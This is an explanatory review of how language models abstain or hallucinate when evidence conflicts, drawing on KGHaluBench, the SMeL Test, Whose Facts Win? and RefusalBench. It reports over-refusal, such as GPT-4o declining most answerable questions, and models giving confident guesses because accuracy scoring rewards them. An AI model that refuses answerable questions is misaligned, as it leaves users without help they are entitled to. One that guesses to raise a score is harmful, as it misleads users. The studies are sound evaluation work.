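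Abdaljalil and colleagues tested six language models in a system that checks scientific claims and answers biomedical questions. The system splits each claim into conditions, and a separate model scores how strongly each sentence of evidence supports or contradicts each condition. The system subtracts the highest contradiction score from the highest support score. If one sentence strongly supports a condition and another strongly contradicts it, the scores nearly cancel and confidence is low. However, the system uses only the largest difference among the critical conditions, so a clear result on one can hide a conflict over another. Accuracy varied only modestly between the six models, while withholding low-confidence answers substantially reduced the error rate when the system still answered a moderate share of cases.

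### When abstaining prevents errors

If two models give the same share of correct answers, the one that abstains more must make fewer errors, because *w* = 1 − *c* − *a*. This relationship is arithmetic, so no experiment could contradict it.

Whether a model abstains on the right questions is an empirical matter. Let *q* be the share of its abstentions that would have been wrong answers if it had answered. Without the option to abstain, the model's error rate would be

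*e* = *w* + *q* × *a*

and its share of correct answers would be *c* + (1 − *q*) × *a*. Abstaining thus prevents *q* × *a* errors and loses (1 − *q*) × *a* correct answers. If the model abstained at random, *q* would equal *e*. The error among answered is

*w*/(1 − *a*) = (*e* − *q* × *a*)/(1 − *a*)

and this is lower than *e* only if *q* is higher than *e*. Under a penalty *L*, the abstentions raise the score if *q* is above 1/(1 + *L*). At a penalty of 3, it is enough for just over a quarter of them to have replaced errors.

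The three shares alone don't determine *q*. If made to answer every question, X would score 70% if it got all the ones it had declined wrong, and about 93% if it had abstained at random.

A researcher can estimate *q* by running the model twice, once with freedom to abstain and once with an instruction to answer:

*q* ≈ (increase in wrong answers)/(decrease in abstentions)

The estimate assumes that the instruction doesn't change the replies to the other questions. The rerun without an "Unknown" option, described earlier, measured *q* on the declined questions alone and gave about 34%.

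In published comparisons, it is easy to mistake an effect of the scoring arithmetic for evidence about the models. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models from 2025 or earlier on recall, without supplying any documents that could conflict. A typical question asks for an overview of about 200 words on the actor Robin Williams, including his occupation, place of birth and children. The grading software first classifies the reply as an abstention, as "aligned" with a reference description, or as a hallucination if it differs too much from that description. It then checks the three facts, but only in aligned replies.

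Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave aligned replies to 38.80% of the questions:

| Model | Aligned | Hallucinated | Abstained | Hallucinated, among replies that weren't abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.80% | 30.00% | 31.20% | 43.64% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.80% | 58.67% | 2.53% | 60.21% |

Robertson and colleagues conclude that abstaining clearly reduces hallucinations. But because the aligned shares were equal, the 28.67-point gap in abstention had to produce an equal gap in hallucination. Llama's lower figure in the last column follows from the same arithmetic. The comparison can't show whether Llama declined the questions it would have got wrong.

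They also take the equal aligned shares to mean that Llama and Gemma have equally broad knowledge. Setting aside Gemma's few abstentions, that would be true only if every reply Llama withheld would have been a hallucination. If some would have been aligned, Llama knew more than Gemma.

Even in these two models' aligned replies, about half of the facts that the software checked were wrong or missing. The benchmark's overall score gives up to three points for correct facts and one point for an abstention. Answering therefore earns a model more than abstaining only if it gets more than one fact right on average. Llama scored 28.89% and Gemma 19.54%, and the credit for abstentions accounts for roughly the whole gap.

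Across models, the abstention rate alone is a poor guide to how often a model hallucinates when it does answer. GPT-OSS 20B declined 55.93% of the questions and hallucinated in 49.56% of its other replies. GPT-5 mini declined nearly as many, 49.67%, but hallucinated in only 7.69% of the rest. GPT-4.1 hardly ever declined and had a hallucination rate of 10.84%. The models differ in what they know as well as in how they abstain, so *q* can't be calculated from these figures either.

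### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that models keep giving confident wrong answers partly because benchmarks reward them for it. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

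Part of Kalai and colleagues' case concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They prove that, under conditions that usually hold after pretraining, a model's error rate when producing statements is at least about twice its error rate when judging whether a given statement is valid. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out if it hasn't seen them. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the data contain no mistakes.

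Later training should correct this by teaching the model to abstain, but it doesn't fully succeed because accuracy scoring favors guessing. An abstention earns 0, while any answer with some chance of being right has an expected score above 0. Guessing a birthday at random, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average. So abstaining never has a higher expected score than guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

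Kalai and colleagues note that the incentive to guess also applies to models that search for documents, whenever the search fails to settle the answer. The incentive is much stronger with contradictory documents than with a question about someone's birthday. If one of two equally credible figures must be right, picking either earns half a point on average.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine grade replies as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a flawed answer could outscore an abstention.

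Their main example uses SimpleQA, an OpenAI set of 4,326 short factual questions. The grading separates correct, incorrect and "not attempted" replies, but developers often report only the accuracy. The first two rows below come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the preprint, and the others from the rerun in the *Nature* article:

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Error among answered |
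|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini, OpenAI's summary | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| o4-mini, OpenAI's summary | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini, rerun | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |
| o4-mini, rerun | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini, rerun, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 78% |
| o4-mini, rerun, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 80% |

In OpenAI's summary, o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.04 points per error would cancel this lead, as would a penalty of about 0.08 in the rerun. When the prompt told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini scored higher. Its lower accuracy had come from abstaining, not from having less knowledge than o4-mini.

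The rerun also gives an estimate of *q*. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini abstained 61.7 points less often, giving 55.9 points more wrong answers and 5.8 points more correct ones. So about 91% of the answers it had withheld would have been wrong. That is higher than the 78% error rate among all the answers it gave when guessing, so it was choosing what to decline better than chance.

Although GPT-5-mini abstained often, it was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would have scored −4.8 points, less than a model that always abstains, so even a high abstention rate can be too low when the questions are this hard.

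In a further experiment, the *Nature* article tests whether accuracy scoring discourages developers from reducing errors. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer, and if not, it abstained. Scores at penalties of 0 and 1 are enough to recover the shares of right and wrong answers, and from these the share of withheld answers that were wrong:

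| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Withheld answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | about 66% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | about 81% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | about 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | about 77% |

Most of the answers the check withheld were wrong for all four models, yet it lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the check improved all four scores. These were leading models in late 2025, run with default settings, so the table isn't a fair ranking of them.

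Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks should state the penalty for errors in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* version.) The four models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but still too rarely. Without the consistency check, all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

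The proof shows which behaviour maximises an accuracy score, but not whether pursuing such scores has made models guess more. Kalai and colleagues argue that it has, because developers use benchmark results to choose data, architectures and algorithms, but they don't test this directly. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it declined to answer about half of SimpleQA and most benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining, so the incentive can't be decisive on its own.

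### Replies and competing explanations

Several later publications accept the point about scoring but disagree about which tasks it applies to. Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same argument when it launched its recall benchmark, but limited it to factual questions because it considers an attempt that might fail still useful in work such as coding. Kalai and colleagues want to add penalties to coding benchmarks too, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. The difference between factual questions and coding probably depends on how easily a user can detect a failure, since users notice when a program doesn't run but can't tell that a budget figure is wrong just by looking at it.

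Researchers also dispute whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the scoring explanation alongside a 2024 proof by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model could avoid hallucination entirely by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. The proof counts any departure from the true answer as a hallucination, which on a plain reading includes an abstention. It therefore concerns something close to the non-correct rate, *w* + *a*, while Kalai and colleagues mean only *w*.

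The pretraining theory gives no guidance on which of two contradictory documents to believe, and neither does the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala on which it builds. In the earlier framework, a statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the body of text from which the training data come. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates in this sense only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. Two contradictory articles would therefore both count as true. The newer theory separates valid statements from errors, but it assumes that the training data contain no errors.

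Human preferences may also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about benchmarks and adds that the people who rate replies during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model trained on their ratings could learn to sound certain even if every benchmark penalised errors, so new scoring rules might remove only part of the incentive to guess.

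## The SMeL Test: how model families handled two contradicting documents

In the SMeL Test (Synthetic Media Literacy Test), which Ahdritz and Kleiman published in August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro often abstained and o3 rarely did. One of the test's three tasks, "resolving contradictions", gives a model a reliable and an unreliable document that answer the same question differently. The score is the non-correct rate, so the main results show how often each model found the right figure, but not whether it otherwise abstained or gave a wrong one.

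### The documents

The questions are about US federal agencies, crimes and natural disasters that don't exist. For each question, Ahdritz and Kleiman chose a type of fact at random and then drew a value for it from a fixed range:

| Topic | Facts and ranges |
|---|---|
| Agency | Budget ($1–200 billion), employees (1,000–25,000), offices (10–400), citizens served (1–60 million), laws that govern it (10–70) |
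| Crime | Witnesses (2 to "more than 100"), victims (1–5), perpetrators (1–4), days until discovery (2–7), money raised on GoFundMe ($50,000–250,000) |
| Disaster | Deaths (10–1,000), damage ($1–40 billion), donations ($10–90 million), days of warning (2–7), years to rebuild (2–10) |

GPT-4o then wrote documents around these facts in the styles of different sources. *Encyclopedia Britannica*, the *New York Times* and Wikipedia count as reliable. The discussion site Reddit, the anonymous message board 4chan, fan fiction and a source labeled only as unknown count as unreliable. Pairing each reliable source with each unreliable one gives 12 pairs. The two documents in a pair give slightly different numbers, like the $11 billion and $9.5 billion in the example of the invented agency. Each model answered 600 questions per pair, or 7,200 in all.

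The prompt shows the web address of each document's supposed source above the text, so a model can judge reliability from the address as well as the style. The prompt also contains irrelevant filler. Ahdritz and Kleiman shuffled the order of the documents.

### The prompt

The instructions tell the model to write only the answer, or "I don't know" if it doesn't know. It must give exactly one answer, without using the word "or". It may consult the documents but doesn't have to. If it does, it should assess the quality of the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

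The instructions allow only the answer in the reply, so a model that follows them can't hedge or name its source, and every wrong answer it gives is a confident error. They also rule out the reply that would help many real users most, which would give both figures and the source of each.

The permission to abstain is harder to interpret, because it applies when the model doesn't know the answer, and the prompt doesn't specify how sure the model has to be to count as knowing. A cautious reader could say that one web page isn't enough to know an agency's budget. But the instruction to discard the less trustworthy source favors answering, since a model that drops the fan-fiction story has only the encyclopedia's $11 billion left. A model that abstains here uses an option the prompt offers but doesn't finish the procedure it describes.

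The prompt also doesn't identify the unreliable document or state a penalty for errors. The paper's table captions describe the models as "explicitly told to ignore the unreliable source", which makes the task sound easier than it is, because the model first has to work out which source is unreliable.

For comparison, a model that picked one of the two numbers at random would have a non-correct rate of about 50%, and one that always abstained would have a rate of 100%.

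### Results by family

Ahdritz and Kleiman tested ten models from four developers: OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two sizes of Gemma 3, which anyone can download; Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning off; and two of Meta's Llama models. All ten date from 2024 or 2025, and nobody appears to have published results for newer models on the same task.

The table gives each model's non-correct rate, averaged over the three pairs with each unreliable source and over all 12 pairs. Ahdritz and Kleiman publish five of the overall averages. The others, marked †, and all the figures in the four single-source columns are calculated from their results for each pair.

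| Model | Reddit | 4chan | Fan fiction | Unknown source | All 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning models* | | | | | |
| o4-mini | 3.6% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.5%† |
| o3-mini | 3.8% | 2.8% | 5.3% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| o3 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 4.7% | 11.4% | 5.4%† |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.7% | 4.9% | 10.7% | 5.1% | 9.3% |
| *Conventional models* | | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 | 29.8% | 13.5% | 22.2% | 13.1% | 19.7%† |
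| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 11.2% | 26.3% | 14.4% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 14.6% | 24.9% | 20.3% | 23.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.5% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 34.5% | 30.0%† |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 22.0% | 27.2% | 33.0% | 30.3%† |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.0% | 20.2% | 33.7% | 35.1% | 32.3% |

The reasoning models did much better than the conventional ones. The weakest reasoning model, Gemini, had less than half the non-correct rate of the strongest conventional model, Claude. In 10 of the 12 pairs, the worst reasoning model did better than the best conventional one.

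The developer alone can't explain this gap, because OpenAI has models in both groups. GPT-4o failed about four to six times as often as OpenAI's three reasoning models, while the conventional models of four different developers were within 13 points of one another. The test included no reasoning models from Anthropic or Meta, so it can't show whether a reasoning Claude or Llama would also have been in the top group.

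Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that no model consistently prefers the reliable source. Every model did fail on some questions in every pair, but their failure rates differed widely. The non-correct rate was at most 7.2% in every pair for o4-mini, but reached 48.2% for Gemma 3 4B when the *New York Times* contradicted Reddit, which is indistinguishable on this test from choosing at random.

### Size within a family

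Larger models did not reliably do better. Llama 3.3 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, yet its average non-correct rate was two percentage points higher. Most of that difference comes from fan fiction, where the larger model failed 33.7% of the time and the smaller one 27.2%. With 4chan as the unreliable source, the larger model did slightly better in all three pairs. The two models also belong to different releases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

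Gemma 3 is a cleaner comparison because both sizes come from the same release, and here size did help. The 27B model did better than the 4B model in every pair, often by only a point or two but by 14 points against the unknown source. Averaged over all pairs, the non-correct rate was 30.0% for the 4B model and 23.3% for the 27B model, which has nearly seven times as many parameters. The larger Gemma still failed more than twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

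OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but the names suggest that o3 is larger than o3-mini and o4-mini. If so, the larger size brought no overall improvement here either. All three models were so accurate that they had little room to improve, and one unusual result accounts for o3's higher average.

### Which sources misled the models

The conventional models' failure rate depended heavily on which unreliable source was used. On average, they failed on 35.3% of the questions when the source was Reddit and 16.7% when it was 4chan, with fan fiction (about 27%) and the unknown source (about 25%) in between. This is roughly the order a careful reader might expect, since Reddit has many well-informed posts and 4chan has a reputation for hoaxes. It suggests that the conventional models used information about the sources, but gave it too little weight to get every question right. Ahdritz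 and Kleiman propose that the task could be used to measure how much a model trusts a given source.

The models reacted differently to a document from an unknown source. Claude and GPT-4o resisted it about twice as well as one from Reddit. The unknown-source document misled Llama 3.3 70B more than fan fiction did.

Of the three reliable sources, models were usually least accurate with the *New York Times*. It had the highest non-correct rate in 37 of the 40 pairings of ten models with four unreliable sources. Models may trust a newspaper less than an encyclopedia, or GPT-4o's imitation news stories may have stated the figures less plainly than its imitation encyclopedia articles. Testing models on each reliable document alone would distinguish between these explanations.

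### Two results that break the pattern

Gemini and o3 each did far worse in one pair than their other results would suggest, and both pairs involve Wikipedia:

| Reliable source | Gemini 2.5 Pro, against Reddit | o3, against the unknown source |
|---|---|---|
| *Encyclopedia Britannica* | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| *New York Times* | 12.7% | 4.7% |
| Wikipedia | **29.3%** | **27.7%** |

Chance can't explain either figure, because the margin of error on each is only 3.6 points. In each pair, only that one model lost its advantage, and the other three reasoning models failed on at most 6.0% of the questions. GPT-4o failed on 26.3% of the Wikipedia and Reddit questions, slightly better than Gemini. On the pair where o3 lost its advantage, Claude failed on only 10.7% of the questions.

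Gemini showed a partly similar pattern when the unreliable source was fan fiction. It failed on 16.0% of questions with Wikipedia as the reliable source, compared with 6.7% for *Britannica* and 9.3% for the *New York Times*. Volunteers write Wikipedia, much as they write Reddit posts and fan fiction, so Gemini may have treated these sources as closer in quality and abstained more often. This is a guess, and the 4chan results don't fit it well, because ordinary users also write 4chan posts and Gemini failed on only 5.3% of those questions.

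The figure for o3 is stranger, because its non-correct rate with Wikipedia was only 2.5% to 3.5% against the other three unreliable sources. The closely related o3-mini and o4-mini also had non-correct rates of just 4.0% and 3.2% on the pair where o3 failed. These results are hard to reconcile with a real preference for an unknown source over Wikipedia. A technical fault in that one run, such as a batch of empty replies, could produce the same figure, although nothing published confirms one. Checking the individual replies would show which explanation is right.

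This one result changes o3's place in the ranking. Its average over the other 11 pairs is 3.4%, about the same as o4-mini's.

### How Gemini and o3 failed

Gemini's average non-correct rate of 9.3% is higher than o3's 5.4%, but the mix of failures probably differs. Since o3 rarely abstained, nearly all of its failures must have been wrong numbers. Gemini often replied "I don't know", so some of its failures gave the user no number but didn't mislead them.

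The published tables don't divide the failures in the 12 pairs into errors and abstentions. If o3 never abstained, it gave a wrong number for 5.4% of the questions. Gemini gave fewer wrong numbers if abstentions made up more than 3.9 points of its 9.3% failure rate, or about 42% of its failures. In that case, Gemini would be less accurate than o3 by the published score but less likely to mislead a user who acts on the reply.

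The same difference appears in another part of the SMeL Test, where the only document with an answer is unreliable. Gemini abstained on many of those questions, while o3 abstained on almost none.

The study covers only one Gemini model, a preview version from March 2025, so the two habits can't be taken to describe two model families. The version of o3 dates from April 2025, and a different release of either model could behave differently.

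### The version with real news

To check whether the results depended on documents written by GPT-4o, Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the task with real news articles. In each pair, one article came from the news agency Reuters and the other from an unknown source. The researchers added a contradiction about the colour of someone's shirt or the brand of their watch, choosing two different values at random from seven colours or nine brands. In one pair, Colin Powell, the former US secretary of state, wore a yellow shirt in one article and a pink one in the other.

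The articles are real, but the details are invented, so a model still can't answer from memory. Its political views and knowledge of events are also unlikely to affect its answers about shirts and watches.

Five models took this version. Gemini answered 150 questions and the others 413 each. The closest comparison in the main dataset is the average over the three pairs with an unknown source:

| Model | Real news | Invented subjects, unknown source |
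|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 17.2% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.2% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.1% | 35.1% |

Every model did worse on real news, and the order of the five stayed the same. Ahdritz and Kleiman take this as evidence that the trends in the synthetic data also hold for real text. The unchanged order supports that conclusion, but the gaps between models changed. Gemini's non-correct rate rose by 19 points, more than any other model's, and its lead over GPT-4o shrank by about half.

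Gemini was tested on only 150 questions, so its figure has a margin of error of 6.8 points. Its 4.8-point lead over GPT-4o could easily be due to chance, and so could its 6.8-point gap behind o3-mini. o3-mini clearly leads GPT-4o, by 11.6 points with a margin of error of about 6. The finding that reasoning models do better on real news therefore depends mainly on o3-mini's result.

The added details may also have made the task harder to interpret. An agency has one budget in a given year, but a man can wear a yellow shirt on Monday and a pink one on Tuesday. Unless the question and the articles specify the occasion, both documents could be right, and a reader could reasonably decline to choose between them.

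### Two readings of Gemini's 24% and 22%

Ahdritz and Kleiman report that Gemini had a hallucination rate of 24.0% on real news and an abstention rate of 0.22. Whether Gemini often gave wrong answers or only often abstained depends on how these two figures are related.

Taken literally, the paper's definition of a hallucination for this task counts abstentions, so the 24.0% includes them. Gemini failed on 36 of the 150 questions, abstaining on 33 and answering three incorrectly.

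The other reading is that the 24.0% covers wrong answers only and the abstentions come on top of it. Gemini would then have failed on 69 of the 150 questions:

| | Abstentions included in the 24% | Abstentions added to the 24% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 114 (76%) | 81 (54%) |
| Wrong | 3 (2%) | 36 (24%) |
| Abstained | 33 (22%) | 33 (22%) |
| Error among answered | 2.6% | 30.8% |

A third possibility is that the 24.0% is the error rate among answered questions only, but the published margin of error makes this unlikely. The paper reports a margin of 6.8 points, which matches a 24.0% rate on all 150 questions. The same rate on the 117 answered questions would have a margin of 7.7 points.

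One sentence in the paper seems to favour the second reading. It calls the abstention rate of 0.22 high and adds that Gemini behaved the same way on the synthetic data. If abstentions count as hallucinations, Gemini can't have abstained on more than 9.3% of the synthetic questions with two contradictory documents, which is well below 22%. But the remark could also refer to the task with a single unreliable document, where Gemini abstained much more often.

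The first reading fits the rest of the evidence better. It uses the definition as written and agrees with the paper's statement that Gemini followed o3-mini closely and distinguished between sources better than the conventional models. On the second reading, Gemini would have failed on 46% of the questions, more than Llama 3.3 70B even if Llama's 43.1% already included all its abstentions. Gemini would also have picked the wrong article in nearly a third of its answers, although it failed on only about 5% of the comparable synthetic questions. Only a count of the individual replies can show which reading is correct.

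The choice between the readings affects which model looks best. Suppose o3-mini never abstained, so that it got 82.8% right and 17.2% wrong. If Gemini got 76% right and 2% wrong, the two models tie when

76 − 2*L* = 82.8 − 17.2*L*

which gives a penalty *L* of about 0.45 points per wrong answer. Gemini is the better choice at any higher penalty. This break-even point would be higher if some of o3-mini's failures were abstentions. On the second reading, Gemini got only 54% right and 24% wrong, and o3-mini would beat it at every penalty.

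### Gemini's explanation of its abstentions

Ahdritz and Kleiman asked Gemini to explain its abstentions and to say whether the documents looked equally reliable. Most of its explanations resembled the one about Colin Powell's shirt. There, Gemini replied that it didn't know because the documents conflicted, but added that the Reuters article was more trustworthy.

Gemini had therefore identified the better source but still did not use it. Ahdritz and Kleiman see a gap between a model's ability to recognise a reliable source and its ability to act on that recognition. If the 24% includes abstentions, this gap accounts for nearly all of Gemini's failures on real news. Its non-correct rate would have fallen to 2% if it had given the Reuters value in all 33 cases.

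The explanations are weaker evidence than they appear. The original prompt asked for source quality in general terms, but the researchers' follow-up asked directly whether these documents were equally reliable, and Gemini may have compared them only then. A model's explanation also may not describe how it produced its answer.

A model can also prefer one source and still have reason to abstain. Gemini could have trusted Reuters more and still have put the chance that the shirt was yellow at, say, 70%. With a high enough penalty for errors, abstaining would then be correct. The prompt mentioned no penalty and told the model to discard the weaker source, so abstaining was wrong for this test. Outside the test, the same reply could reflect reasonable caution about a detail that two articles report differently.

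Later work measures the two abilities separately. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), the Learn2Discern benchmark distinguishes models that estimate a source's reliability badly from models that underuse a correct estimate. It attributes altered answers to real news sites and takes the sites' reliability from outside ratings. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of its experiments asks models to rate a source's reliability before they revise an answer, which tests whether their replies follow their stated judgement. Adding that request to the SMeL prompt before the question would show whether Gemini still abstained after naming the better source.

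### Limits of the test

Ahdritz and Kleiman consider the synthetic documents the most important limitation. GPT-4o can't perfectly imitate the writing on Reddit or in *Britannica*, so a model that judges sources by fine details of style more than by the web address may do worse here than on genuine pages. The version with real news partly removes this problem but covers only one pair of sources.

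Ahdritz and Kleiman also acknowledge that some models suspected the facts were fictional. That suspicion could itself cause abstention, since "I don't know" is a sensible reply about an agency that doesn't exist. The ranges for the random values may have added to it. A federal agency with a budget of $190 billion would be among the largest in the United States, so there is good reason to doubt one that is absent from a model's training data. They answer that a model should follow the instruction to discard poor sources anyway, and that it might be just as suspicious of real events that happened after its training. Both points are fair, but neither shows how many of Gemini's abstentions came from the conflict and how many from doubt about the subject.

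The test's questions are simple, and no prompt contains more than two relevant documents. A chatbot used for research may draw its answer from dozens of pages, several of which repeat the same mistake. Ahdritz and Kleiman expect that better models will eventually need harder versions of the test, with more sources and longer answers. The pair-by-pair results suggest that OpenAI's reasoning models were already close to needing them in the spring of 2025, at least for short questions about two documents. A third SMeL task, in which models write a summary from two sources, was much harder for them.

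The study also leaves out a common kind of conflict, in which a good source has gone out of date. In every question, the wrong document comes from a poor source. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest studying outdated information in future work. A model that always trusted the most reputable web address could score perfectly on this test and still repeat an old encyclopedia figure when a newer one was available.

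## Whether families keep the same habits on other tests and in newer models

Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained often in the SMeL Test, which could be typical of Google's models or specific to that one. If it is typical, several Google models should abstain often, on more than one test and in later releases. Few studies count abstentions on conflicting documents, and those that do mostly cover older models. Their results, together with those from tests of factual recall, suggest that frequent abstention depends more on the individual model than on the model family.

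### Thirteen open-weight models and a third option

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 conventional models that anyone can download: Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma 3, each in several sizes. Every prompt contained two tables about the same invented entity, such as a person, building or organisation. The tables differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and one of the researchers checked by hand that the alternatives were plausible. There were 7,440 conflicting pairs.

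In most of the experiments the model had to pick one of the two values, but in one, Schuster and colleagues added a third option, "Can't be answered". They recorded the probability that each model assigned to each option, rather than having it write a reply, and averaged it over all the pairs and over six arrangements of the tables and options. The average for "Can't be answered" would be the abstention rate of a system that drew its answers at random according to these probabilities. A system that always took the most probable option could abstain more or less often.

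The researchers ran the experiment once without naming any sources and once with an invented source above each table:

| Model | Probability of abstaining, no sources | Probability of abstaining, sources named | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 2.8% | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.2% | 55.9% | +9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.4% | 45.8% | −13.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 29.8% | 40.2% | +10.4 |
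| OLMo-2 7B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 1.0% | 1.3% | +0.3 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9% | 3.8% | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 1.8% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.9% | 41.5% | −2.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.3% | 1.6% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.1% | 12.1% | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.0% | 9.5% | −10.5 |

Without sources, the conflict can't be resolved, so "Can't be answered" is always the right choice. Only three of the 13 models scored above 33.3%, the accuracy expected from picking among the three options at random.

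Abstention rates vary widely within families. They range from 1.5% to 43.9% for Llama and from 2.0% to 59.4% for Qwen2.5, even though the Qwen models all belong to one release. The 7B Qwen model almost never abstains but the 32B model often does, so testing only one of them would give a misleading picture of the family. Only OLMo-2 models behave consistently, answering despite the contradiction.

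Size accounts for part of the difference in abstention. All five models with 8 billion parameters or fewer abstained less than 3% of the time, and the larger Llama and Gemma models abstained more than the smaller ones. But Qwen's 72B model abstained half as often as its 32B model. Training matters too, since Qwen2.5 32B and OLMo-2 32B are the same size but their abstention rates differ by 59 points.

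Naming the source of each table changed the probability of abstaining by three points or less for nine of the 13 models. The probability fell by more than 10 points for Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, and rose by about 10 for Qwen2.5 14B and 72B. Each source was a government office, a newspaper, a private person or a social media user, and the two tables in a pair had sources of different kinds. Abstention should have fallen because this made many of the conflicts resolvable. A civil registry, for example, is better evidence for a birth date than an anonymous account, though there is still little basis for choosing between a private person and a social media user.

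When the models did choose a value, 11 of the 13 ranked the sources in the same order with the third option as without it: government offices first, then newspapers, then individuals. The families therefore largely preferred the same sources but differed widely in how readily they declined to choose.

Repetition overturned that ranking. In a further experiment, one table came from a government office and the other from a social media user. When the social media table appeared twice under the same username, all 13 models switched to its value, with an average shift of 30.0 points. Attributing the two copies to different users had a similar effect (33.9 points). Naming both users above a single copy moved the average by only 6.2 points, and the models still preferred the government. The repeated text therefore mattered much more than the number of people behind it, which is a problem for systems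 that search the web, where sites often copy one another. Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. In one comparison, further training of Gemma 3 4B, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by nearly 80%.

None of these results covers a reasoning model, because Schuster and colleagues excluded step-by-step reasoning from the design. Gemma is also a different line of models from Gemini, so its figure of at most 20% is weak evidence about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

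### RefusalBench: commercial models and defective documents

Commercial models from the same developer vary just as much. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) started from 100 questions that leading models could answer from a supplied Wikipedia passage. Language models then altered the question or the passage in one of six ways, such as removing a necessary fact or adding a contradiction. A contradictory passage might give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. The benchmark has 1,600 of these altered questions, and a second version has 1,506 questions with ten passages each.

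Every kind of damage comes in three strengths. At the lowest, a competent model should answer despite the problem. At the other two, it should refuse and give a code for the reason. The test can therefore measure both false refusals, where the model refuses a question it could have answered, and missed refusals, where it answers a question it should have declined.

With a single passage, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a false refusal rate of 62.8% and a missed refusal rate of 4.3%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model closely related to o3, had rates of 17.8% and 21.5%. The Claude models all fell between these two OpenAI models, with false refusal rates of 32% to 42% and missed refusal rates of about 11%.

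Across the models, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.78, so models that made fewer mistakes of one kind generally made more of the other. We would expect this if the models differ mainly in how readily they refuse, and less in how well they recognise a defective passage.

For some models, the habit also changed with the number of documents. GPT-4o refused 88.4% of all questions with one passage and 92.6% with ten. Claude 4 Sonnet was fairly cautious with one passage, but with ten it answered at least a third of the questions it should have declined. Amazon's Nova Premier answered 53.7% of them. A defect is harder to find among ten passages, so some of these models may have missed it.

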